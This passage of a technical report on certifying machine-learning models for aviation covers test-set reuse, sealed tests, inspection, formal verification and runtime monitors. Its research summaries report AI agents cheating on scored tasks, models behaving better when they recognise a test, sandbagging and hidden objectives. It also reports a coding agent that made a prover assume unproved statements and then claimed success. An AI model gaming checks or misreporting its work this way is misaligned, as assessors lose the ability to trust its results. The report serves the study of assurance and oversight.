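| To pick the best of 10,000 models fixed in advance | about 61,000 |
| For 10,000 submissions, learning only whether each beat the best so far, with 20 improvements | about 710,000 |
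| For 10,000 submissions, with the score after each | around 100 million in the worst case |

The same weights, with the same score, could come from any of these rows. An assessor who receives only the model and its score can't tell how often the developer consulted the test set, and so can't tell which number of images to require. EASA acknowledges a version of this problem, noting that if a team changes its data or training after a poor test result, the test set may no longer be valid and the team may need a new one.

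### Whether AI agents overfit in practice

The worst case seems to be rare. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, has a test set of 50,000 images that researchers have reused for years. When other researchers collected new test images in the same way, the best models still did well, and improvements on the old set largely carried over to the new images.

According to Feldman and colleagues, part of the explanation is that ImageNet has 1,000 categories, which makes each correct answer harder to work out from a score. Their best attack inflated accuracy by about three percentage points after 5,000 submissions. A runway detector that only has to decide whether a runway is present has less of this protection.

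*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports tests in which AI agents running on Claude developed models for eight tasks, including image classification and language modelling, in runs of up to several hundred iterations. The agents could see their models' scores on a validation set but not the data in it. On all eight tasks, these scores stayed close to performance on a separate set that the agents never consulted.

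The researchers think agents rarely overfit because successful strategies are simple. To test this, they had another AI model summarise each strategy in at most 32 tokens, or roughly 25 words. A summary that short can contain few accidental details of the validation set. A fresh agent then worked from the summary and the training data, without access to the validation set. At 38 of 41 checkpoints, it came within 5% of the original result or beat it.

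The same agents overfitted readily when the researchers pushed them to. In a second experiment, the researchers gave the agents the validation data and told them to maximise their score whatever it took. For several tasks, the researchers also increased the benefit of memorising by using smaller validation sets or adding wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples.

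Fresh agents could not reproduce these false gains from short summaries, so an assessor might treat failure to reproduce a result as a warning sign. With summaries of up to 128 tokens, this check flagged all 38 overfitted checkpoints and 6 of the other 64. Like replaying the agent's log, though, it would not reveal a gap in the training data, such as the missing haze images.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found a different cause for misleading scores. In *AIRA2*, they had agents compete in 30 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. In one version, the agents measured their own performance on data splits they made themselves. On average, they placed at the 57th percentile against human competitors after 24 hours and no higher after 72.

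In the other version, a separate program measured performance on fixed data with hidden labels, and used further unseen data to choose the final model. The agents then reached the 72nd percentile after 24 hours and the 76th after 72 hours. Choosing the final model on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well, so the team concluded that noisy evaluation, rather than memorisation, had caused most of the trouble. Lucky data splits had made poor models look good, and a bug in one evaluation program had produced perfect scores. The team adds that true overfitting may still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

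These experiments make a guarantee based on an agent's validation score look more plausible than the worst-case formula suggests. But the good results came from agents that had no access to the hidden data and ran for hundreds of steps, not 10,000. To rely on these results, an assessor has to know that the developer enforced similar limits.

### A sealed test set held by the certifier

The certifier can keep a test set that the developer never sees, so that she does not have to reconstruct how often the developer consulted the test data. Her staff collect and label the images, run the submitted model themselves and record each use of the test set. They also keep a digital fingerprint of the model file so they can later confirm that the aircraft carries the model they tested.

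The feedback that agents receive has to be sparse because it can leak answers. In the first experiment of *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents working on recordings of Quran recitation, the agents received a failure report that included the expected answers. For the second experiment, the researchers removed the answers from the report, froze a random split of the recordings, and scored each final solution themselves on the part that the agent had not used.

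A certifier could go further and tell the applicant only whether the model passed. If she allows ten attempts, she has only ten models to guard against, because each new attempt depends only on the earlier failures. About 26,500 images would then be enough for a one-point margin. The disadvantage is that an applicant whose detector fails does not learn why.

Other schemes allow more queries. Dwork and colleagues designed a "reusable holdout" that confirms the developer's own estimate when it is close to the truth and otherwise gives a deliberately imprecise answer. Such a set can support a very large number of queries as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one bit of feedback, whether a model beat the best so far. On all eight tasks, these agents did at least as well as those that saw full scores. The figure of 710,000 images in the table's third row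 comes from the formula by Bertran and colleagues.

A sealed test would have a good chance of catching the runway agent's mistake with the hazy images, even though nobody knows about the mistake. If the certifier samples real approaches at random, some will be hazy, and a detector that fails on all 75 hazy images will produce a cluster of errors. The overall score might still pass, so she would have to group the errors by visibility to see the cluster.

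She may also be unable to tell whether the detector was trained on images of the same runways. The world has a limited number of runways, and the sealed images may show some that are also in the training data. The test would then be weak evidence of how the detector performs at unfamiliar airports. She could use runways that are not in the developer's data, but she would need a reliable list of the training data to identify them. This is harder when a model starts from a large pre-trained network, because the company that trained the network may be the only one that knows what data it used. Bertran and colleagues suggest collecting test data after the model's training ended, but new photographs of a runway in the training data would still not test the detector on an unfamiliar one.

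A sealed test set also goes out of date when an airline fits a new camera or an airport resurfaces its runway.

### Models that pass the same test and behave differently

Two models with the same score on a well-designed sealed test can behave differently in service. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Neither the test nor the training process distinguishes between these models, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

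For example, suppose one runway detector has learned to detect runways by their painted markings and another by the contrast between dark asphalt and green grass. Both may find 98% of runways in the sealed test. If they are later used at a desert airport, where there is no grass, the second might fail while the first works normally.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading training data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious spots. Every well-trained network would tend to rely on them, since the marks help on such data. With underspecification, two networks trained on the same data by the same program can differ because of something as trivial as the random numbers that set their initial weights.

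The researchers looked for underspecification in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. They trained models that performed equally well on ordinary tests, then compared them on stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary tests don't measure. A stress test might compare performance between groups of cases, use images from a different instrument, or change one feature of an image to see whether the model's answer changes. They found evidence of underspecification in every application.

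Underspecification limits process evidence even more than product evidence. If the same documented process can produce a detector that works in the desert and one that doesn't, an assessor can't determine which one she has from even a perfect record of the process. She can find out only by testing the file itself. For the same reason, a team that retrains an approved detector should repeat the stress tests, even if it changes only the random starting point. Teams that repeat training runs for EASA's objective on stable learning (LM-11) would also learn more if they compared the resulting models on stress tests as well as on average performance.

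Somebody still has to think of the right stress tests. A person who knows that the detector may be used at desert airports can ask for desert images without knowing anything about its development. But a test designer can choose better tests if she knows which shortcuts the detector could have learned from the training data, and she has to look at the data to find out.

### Systems that respond to being tested

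Testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in a test as in service. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of designing diesel cars to behave differently during emissions tests. The cars' software recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

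A small image network has no concept of a test, although it might respond to a feature that only the test images share, such as traces of the camera that took them. Large language models can recognise a test from its content. This matters when a certifier has to judge a development agent or a product that contains a large general model.

Some models also exploit the scoring. In June 2026 METR, a US nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how many hours they take a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider either figure robust.

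A statistical formula can't determine which of those two numbers to use, because they come from the same test runs. Somebody has to look at how the model reached each answer and decide whether it did the task. Even testing a finished product can therefore require a kind of process evidence, a record of what the product did during the test.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or doing badly on purpose. After this training, o3 acted covertly in 0.4% of test cases, down from 13%.

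Part of this improvement probably came from models behaving better because they recognised the test. The trained models remarked more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, the models took more covert actions, and when they added such remarks, the models took fewer.

A larger test set would not help here, because 15,000 cases would only give the assessor a very precise estimate of how the system behaves when it detects a test. Her best options are to make the tests hard to distinguish from real use, or to inspect the model's internals for signs that it has detected a test.

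### Looking inside the model

An assessor who has the model's weights can also study how it reaches its answers. A common tool for image networks is a heat map of the pixels that most influenced the answer. If the map for a runway detector highlights the grass beside the runway, the assessor has a reason to test the detector on runways without grass.

Some saliency maps are unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random values. Some popular methods still produced much the same maps, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned.

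The most instructive trial of inspection is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), in which researchers at Anthropic gave a language model a secret aim. The aim was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, by exploiting their known errors. The researchers also trained the model not to admit this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim.

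Three of the teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only question the model and read its answers, and did not find it. Because only one team worked without access to the weights and data, the experiment can't show how often teams without that access would fail.

All three winners eventually found documents in the training data that described the behaviour. Some used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that researchers can try to interpret. They inspected the model to work out where to look, then used the retained data to find out what the model had learned. This matters for certification because an assessor would have much less to work with if an applicant handed over the weights but not the data.

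Anthropic has since tried to automate such audits. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI investigator found the hidden aim in 13% of its attempts, and in 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the trial to 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Tools that worked well on their own often failed to help an AI investigator when it used them in a longer audit.

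Behaviours that researchers had planted were also easier to find when the model had learned them from written documents than when it had learned them from examples of the behaviour. An assessor who doesn't know how a model was trained therefore can't easily judge how much to trust an audit that finds no problems.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse than they could on certain tests. A second team could not reliably identify them. A little extra training on a correct example consistently restored the underperforming models to their full ability. However, it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

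In all these trials, the researchers knew what there was to find because they had planted it. An assessor with a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. If inspection turns up a suspicious feature, she can design a test to confirm it, but if it turns up nothing, the tools may have missed a problem. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant some kinds of behaviour in a model so that no practical inspection will find them.

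## Formal verification of the finished model

Tests and inspection find only the problems that somebody samples or looks for. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model behaves in a stated way for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has thought of. If a proof shows that a runway detector never mistakes a taxiway for a runway on any image in the set, neither a training flaw nor a planted behaviour can cause that mistake on those images.

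A formal proof about a neural network states that for every input in a set *X*, the network's output is in a set *Y*. For a collision-avoidance network, *X* might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and *Y* every output that advises a turn. The program that searches for the proof uses only the network's weights and a description of *X* and *Y*, not the training data, the logs or the developer's reasons. It therefore works just as well on a model that an agent built through 10,000 experiments whose records nobody has read.

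For networks that classify images, researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular image don't change the answer. Suppose the network computes a score *fₖ*(*x*) for each class *k* and picks the class with the highest score, and *c* is the correct class for the image *x*. The network is robust around *x* within a distance *ε* if

*f_c*(*x′*) > *fₖ*(*x′*) for every *k* ≠ *c* and every *x′* with maxᵢ |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

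Each *xᵢ* is the brightness of one pixel in one colour, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *ε* = 1/255, each value can stay the same or move up or down by one step of an ordinary digital image. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, so the statement covers up to about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ images, far more than anyone could test.

A prover's results are equally strong however often a developer uses it, unlike a test set's. If an agent submits 10,000 models to a prover and keeps the first that passes, the proof about that model is as good as if a careful team had submitted only that one, because a proof doesn't rely on a sample. But the assessor should choose the images for local robustness proofs, since an applicant could report only the images for which the proof succeeded.

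### A proof worked by hand

A network with two hidden units is enough to show how these programs work. Its inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each lie between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit computes a difference and applies a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The output *y* is the sum of the two units:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

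*y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that *y* is never more than 1.5. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, works out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −1 and 1, so *h*₁ lies between 0 and 1. So does *h*₂, which means *y* lies between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property. For *y* to reach 2, *x*₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than *x*₂, but interval arithmetic does not rule this out because it treats the two units separately.

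The engineer can get a better answer by splitting the inputs into two cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, then *h*₂ is 0 and *h*₁ equals *x*₁ − *x*₂, so *y* lies between 0 and 1. If *x*₁ is smaller, then *h*₁ is 0 and *h*₂ equals *x*₂ − *x*₁, so *y* again lies between 0 and 1. Every input falls into one of these cases, so *y* never exceeds 1 and the property holds. If the property were instead that *y* never exceeds 0.9, it would be false, with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 0 as a counterexample.

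Bound propagation carries ranges of possible values forward through the network. When the ranges are too wide to prove the property, branch-and-bound splits the problem into cases and drops each case once its range proves the property.

Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. For any *z* between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the line (*z* + 1)/2. So *h*₁ is at most (*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 1)/2 and *h*₂ is at most (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2. When the engineer adds these two bounds, the inputs cancel and the sum is 1, which proves the property without any splitting.

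The computation needed grows quickly with the size of the network, because each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may double the number of cases. Ten such units give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds can show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative, so many units need no split, but the bounds get looser with each layer because the looseness in one carries over into the next. A larger set of inputs also leaves more units undecided, which is one reason most proofs about images cover only very small changes.

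### The ACAS Xu networks

The best-known case in this field is a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its engineers computed a large table of advisories, then trained 45 networks to imitate it to save memory. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time remaining. Each network has 300 hidden units in six layers. Its five inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories.

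*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of ReLU networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. Apart from the ReLUs, a network consists of linear formulas, which standard software solves easily. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that each ReLU has two possible cases, so the number of combinations grows exponentially. Reluplex therefore solves the linear part first and splits a ReLU into its cases only when necessary. *DeepSafe* (2017), which used Reluplex to look for small input changes that fool a network, adds that the solver can often safely ignore many of the ReLUs. Reluplex is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved, and complete, meaning that it always reaches an answer if it has enough time.

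The researchers wrote ten properties. One is that the network will not report "no conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, for a total of 186 checks. In the original work, the checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools each settled all 186 checks with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools proved 139 of the properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. An assessor needs the counterexamples as much as the proofs, because each counterexample is a specific encounter between two aircraft in which the network breaks a rule. Engineers can work out whether the encounter is dangerous, then retrain the network or keep part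 of the original table on board as a fallback.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition between tools that verify neural networks. For each problem, a tool has to prove that a network has a given property, or find a counterexample, within a time limit. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round had 13 tools and 30 sets, with 553 networks and 3,618 problems.

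The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch-and-bound with straight-line bounds like those in the example above. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. This figure is inflated because nearly a third of the problems involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 weights. The table gives its results for a range of networks.

| Network | Weights | Property | Problems | Proved | Disproved |
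|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice follows ten safety rules | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Component life predictor | 60,000 to 262,000 | Prediction responds sensibly to sensor changes | 62 | 45 | 17 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same answer if each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 45 | 0 | 36 |
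| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | Same answer after small pixel changes | 200 | 139 | 38 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same answer after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its number of weights. The winning tool proved all 18 properties of VGG-16, but some of these allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are less than a thousandth of VGG-16's size, but they use more complicated functions than ReLU, and the designers of their problem set had removed the easiest problems. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign classifiers.

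Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. The 2026 problems include networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One of them classifies 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer is correct and stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 2/255. For a comparable network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures fall to 57.2% and 35.5%.

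The second figure in each pair, called certified accuracy, works well with a sealed test set. If the assessor draws the images at random from the conditions of service, she can count an image as a pass when the model's answer is correct and provably stable, and calculate a margin of error as for any other test. But few certifiers would accept a runway detector that was provably stable on only two-thirds of its images.

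#### When the verifier is wrong

A faulty verification program may report a proof that is wrong. In the competition's main track in 2026, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The worst had 955 such failures, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The tool in fourth place had 94, and the winner had one, on a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. The published totals don't separate false counterexamples, which waste an engineer's time, from false proofs, which could put a dangerous model into service.

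Assessors should be careful about accepting a tool's reported proofs. For example, a tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the winner proved 123. ACT had also given ten incorrect results on other sets. Nobody found a counterexample to its extra 77 claims, so the organisers gave it full points. However, the designers of the vision transformer set had removed images on which a standard attack could fool the model, and they warn that the set may not expose an unsound tool.

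An assessor could ask for the same result from two independently written verifiers. It would be better for the verifier to write out each step of its proof for a separate program to check. The applicant would then have to qualify only the checker, which could be much simpler than the verifier. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal for the competition.

Two researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write the second-place tool, Vibecheck, in two months. It solved 3,108 problems in the main track with no recorded errors, fewer than the winner had. The organisers judged it by its answers and did not need to know how the agent had written it. This is encouraging for product evidence, though success on these problems would not qualify the tool for an unfamiliar kind of network.

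A property proved for the trained model can also fail to hold on the aircraft. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Ladner and colleagues note that numerical details can change a borderline case from valid to invalid. The applicant therefore has to show that the property still holds after engineers convert the model for the aircraft's computer.

### Proofs as evidence for learning assurance

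Aviation already accepts proofs about ordinary software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers replace some testing and review with formal methods. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA)*, published by EASA and Collins Aerospace in 2023, examines how to use formal methods on machine learning.

Collins also contributed the component life predictor to VNN-COMP as a realistic aviation example. The network reads a series of sensor measurements from a part such as a bearing and estimates how long the part will last. Collins cites the ForMuLA report to explain why checking correctness and robustness is a crucial step towards showing that a model has no unintended functions.

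Engineers can write useful properties for this network because they understand how parts wear out. Collins proposed three types:

- **Robustness:** the estimate stays within limits when between 2 and 16 of the several hundred inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate moves in the expected direction when measurements shift steadily one way.
- **If-then:** whenever the inputs fall in certain ranges, the estimate falls in an expected range.

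Seven tools solved all 62 problems. Such results would be strong evidence that a model meets some of EASA's objectives. An if-then proof shows that the model meets a requirement (LM-10), and a robustness proof shows that it is stable under sensor noise (LM-12). But LM-12 requires stability across the whole ODD, and the robustness and monotonicity properties apply only near measurements randomly chosen from a test set. An applicant would have to prove many more such properties, or properties that cover wider ranges, to cover the whole ODD.

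### A proof needs a specification

The most serious limit on formal verification is that somebody has to write down what the network should do. This is possible for ACAS Xu because the inputs are distances, angles and speeds. An engineer can define "directly ahead" as a range of angles and use the original table to specify which advice is acceptable. Under the Overarching Properties, the proof supports Correctness, but the engineers still have to show Intent by other means.

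A camera outputs a grid of brightness values. Nobody can define "there is an aircraft in this image" in terms of those values, just as nobody can write complete requirements for the runway detector.

Researchers avoid the problem by starting from an image that a person has labelled and proving that small changes don't affect the answer. One benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a simplified version of YOLO, a network that draws boxes around objects. The task is to prove that at least one box still identifies the same object after any small change to the image. The winner did this in 66 of 72 cases. These proofs show that if the object is in the original image, the network will also find it in nearly identical ones, but they don't cover different images of the same object.

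Realistic changes are much larger than those these proofs cover. On the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255, haze might brighten a patch of dark asphalt from 60 to 120, which is 60 times the change covered when *ε* is 1/255. Even changes described in physical terms can be tiny. In a VNN-COMP set about indoor robots, the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Local proofs would therefore not reveal that the agent had removed the hazy images from the runway detector's data. Every proof might succeed around the images that remained. If the assessor supplied her own hazy images, she would discover the problem as soon as the detector missed a runway, before she tried to prove anything. Vidot and colleagues likewise say that robustness to small changes is only part of showing that a system performs its intended function.

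#### Describing images with another network

Engineers can verify broader claims about a network that processes images by joining it to a second network that generates them. VNN-COMP includes a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. Its developers joined it to a generator that draws the camera's view from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, so an engineer can write a property such as "whenever the aircraft is between one and two metres left of the line, the controller steers right". The actual properties in VNN-COMP compare the controller with a simpler mathematical model of it. Nine of the tools settled all 60 problems about this network.

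The proof applies only to images that the generator can produce. If its developers trained it only on images of clear days, no combination of the four inputs will produce haze, so a proof that covers every input still doesn't cover haze. The generator is in effect part of the specification, so an assessor would have to check what data it was trained on and whether its images match the real world. For that she needs a development record or a separate set of tests.

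### Agents that write code with proofs

Airborne machine learning also depends on ordinary code that prepares the camera image, runs the model and passes on the result. If an agent writes this code, a prover can check it against a specification without relying on the agent's account of its work.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a large trial at the German security company secunet, in which AI agents wrote encryption and communication software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for proof. When a proof failed, the agent received the error message and tried again. A human supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the results but wrote no code or proofs. The prover confirmed 49,280 statements about the software. Philipp switched to another company's AI model during the project and saw no difference in quality, which suggests that the result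 depended more on the prover than on the particular agent.

The trial needed an estimated twentieth to fortieth of the human time that comparable work takes by hand, based on one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM. A junior developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write and verify a comparable version, while supervising the agent took about six hours. That is a factor of 40, which drops to about 20 after adding time for review and for preparing the agent's instructions. Philipp calls the comparison illustrative, and a more experienced developer might have narrowed the gap.

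For most of the software, the proofs show only that the program will not fail in ways such as reading outside an array or overflowing a number. Philipp proved that the code computes the right result for only a few components. The gap matters because some serious defects passed every proof:

- In FrodoKEM, the agent always packed two bits into each number. This is right for the smallest version of the scheme and wrong for the larger ones, and published test cases exposed the error.
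- In SSH, a protocol for secure connections, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. The connection appeared to start normally, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the program with an independent one.

In both cases, nobody had written the relevant requirement as a statement to prove. Tests against something the agent had not written found the errors, which supports Dykstra's preference for such checks.

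The agent also cheated when it couldn't prove some statements about another encryption scheme. It used a command that tells the prover to assume they are true, then reported success. Philipp noticed this and banned using the command to cover up weak code. The agent then started marking sections of code as exempt from proof. Some exemptions are legitimate, so Philipp could not ban them too and relied on human review. An assessor who receives a proof from an agent should therefore first check for assumptions and exemptions, which a simple program can list.

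#### FORGE and proofs about nothing

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, a system that verifies Java code written by an AI model. Few industrial engineers use languages designed for proof, so FORGE lets the AI write restricted Java and translates it into mathematical models. Three provers check these models, and FORGE turns each failure into instructions for the AI's next attempt. The researchers tried it on controllers for a ground robot, an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for chemical leaks.

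All 15 full runs passed every check within two or three attempts. None of 30 single attempts without feedback passed, but this comparison exaggerates the benefit of feedback. All ten single attempts for the chemical detector failed to compile, and all ten for the ground robot contained a name that clashed with a reserved word, which is not a safety defect. In a more convincing comparison, the researchers ran the system 15 more times and gave the AI the errors from compiling and translating the code but not from the provers. Every run ended with code that failed at least one prover.

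Early versions of FORGE could also pass without proving anything useful, because they generated statements that were trivially true. The researchers rewrote the templates and added a check for empty statements. With any verification tool, an assessor who counts successful proofs without reading what they state could accept trivial ones as evidence.

The proofs in FORGE are about the translated models, and nobody has shown that the translation always preserves the meaning of the Java code. Wei and colleagues describe the output as evidence toward an assurance case, "not a certification". They list what an applicant would still need, including process evidence, tool qualification, independent review and a check that the requirements are right. Checking the requirements is the hardest of these for a tool to help with.

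### What people still have to understand

In both projects, people spent less effort on the code and more on specifying what it should do. Wei and colleagues had to write 23 to 81 requirements for each robot, which they describe as substantial work. Philipp concludes that when agents produce verified code with little effort, the bottleneck becomes specifying it correctly and checking the specification against the published standard.

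Formal verification makes it more realistic to expect someone to understand the system. An engineer can learn the ten ACAS Xu properties thoroughly, whereas nobody can absorb 10,000 experiments. In a comprehension audit of the kind Bodkin and colleagues propose, auditors could ask her why a rule applies up to a certain distance, which encounters the rules leave out and what would happen if a sensor gave a false reading. She could answer without knowing how the network was trained.

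Engineers must write the specifications themselves or check them closely. In Philipp's project the agent wrote most of the specifications, and a person reviewed them. If an agent misreads a standard, it can write a specification, a program and a set of tests that all contain the same mistake and so agree with one another. A proof also can't correct people's bad decisions. For example, an attempt to prove that Boeing's MCAS software met its specification would have succeeded, despite the bad decisions behind that specification.

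Engineers can write down part of the runway detector's specification, such as the largest acceptable error in the runway's position or how steady the output must be from one frame to the next. The images define the rest, so the engineers who sign the specification have to know which images it includes and which the agent removed.

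## Runtime assurance: limiting the model while it operates

Runtime assurance is an architecture in which a simpler, trusted monitor overrides an untrusted component before it can cause harm. The applicant accepts that a runway detector, for example, will sometimes be wrong, and shows that its errors can't endanger the aircraft rather than proving in advance that it is right on every image. An assessor would then have much less reason to ask how an agent developed the detector.

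The US Air Force has used this approach on F-16 fighters since 2014, with the pilot as the untrusted component. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 on which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Its designers only had to work out how to recognise when it was nearly too late to pull up, not predict why a pilot might fail to do so.

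### Monitor, switch and fallback

Engineers call the basic version of this architecture Simplex. Lui Sha and his colleagues developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s so that engineers could try new control software on a running system without endangering it. It repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The untrusted component proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts where that command would take the system, and checks whether the fallback could still keep the system safe from there.
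3. If it could, the switch passes the command on unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch passes on the fallback's command instead, such as Auto GCAS's roll and pull-up.

The second step requires more than current safety. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, moving at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but braking can't prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to act while the fallback still works. If the system starts in a state from which the fallback could keep it safe, and the monitor only accepts commands that lead to another such state, the fallback is always available.

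The program that proposes the fallback doesn't have to be trustworthy either, if the monitor checks each complete escape route before relying on it. If the program fails to find a new route, the system follows the last one that passed. An agent could in principle write both this program and the main controller, as long as someone else could vouch for the monitor's check.

### A monitor for a braking car

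Suppose a neural network drives a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is to brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the brakes take effect half a second after the monitor acts. With speed *v*, delay *t* and deceleration *a*, the car needs a distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*)

The car travels 15 metres during the delay and another 75 while braking, so the monitor must act while the obstacle is at least 90 metres away. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car moves 3 metres between checks. A check at 92 metres therefore has to trigger the brakes, because by the next check the obstacle would be 89 metres away.

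The formula doesn't refer to the network, so it gives the same answer whether careful engineers trained the network or an agent picked it from 10,000 candidates, and even if the network is aimed at the obstacle. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers don't have to verify the monitor again when they change the main controller. This would help a company whose agents retrain the controller every week.

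The guarantee depends on the monitor's physical assumptions being correct. On a wet road, a car that can brake at only 3 metres per second squared needs 165 metres to stop. A monitor that triggered braking 90 metres from the obstacle would let the car hit it at about 21 metres per second. Engineers can plan for the worst road surface they expect, but the car will then brake earlier than necessary whenever the road is dry.

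#### When the distance comes from a network

The monitor also needs the distance to the obstacle. If a second neural network estimates it from a camera image, the monitor inherits that network's errors. Suppose the network overestimates distances by 20%. When it reports 90 metres, the obstacle is really 75 metres away. The car travels 15 metres during the delay, brakes over the remaining 60 and hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second, or 48 km/h. If the network doesn't detect the obstacle, the car never brakes.

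If engineers knew that the estimate was never more than 20% too high, they could set the monitor to act at a reported distance of 108 metres. But they would have to establish that limit by testing the network on representative images, which are difficult to choose, and the assessor would again want to know whether an agent had removed images taken in haze. A monitor that used radar would avoid much of this, because engineers understand radar's errors better and radar doesn't share the camera's problems with haze.

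### The ASTM standard and the regulators

ASTM International published a standard for this architecture in aircraft, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered how drones fly. The edition ASTM lists as active, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more broadly. It is still meant mainly for drones, but ASTM says parts of it may suit crewed aircraft.

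The standard is relevant to agent-built models because it offers runtime assurance as an alternative when an applicant can't obtain the usual DO-178 evidence. It calls the untrusted part of a system the complex function. One appendix treats the pilot as the complex function in a ground-collision system, even though the pilot is licensed, and another covers an autopilot based on machine learning.

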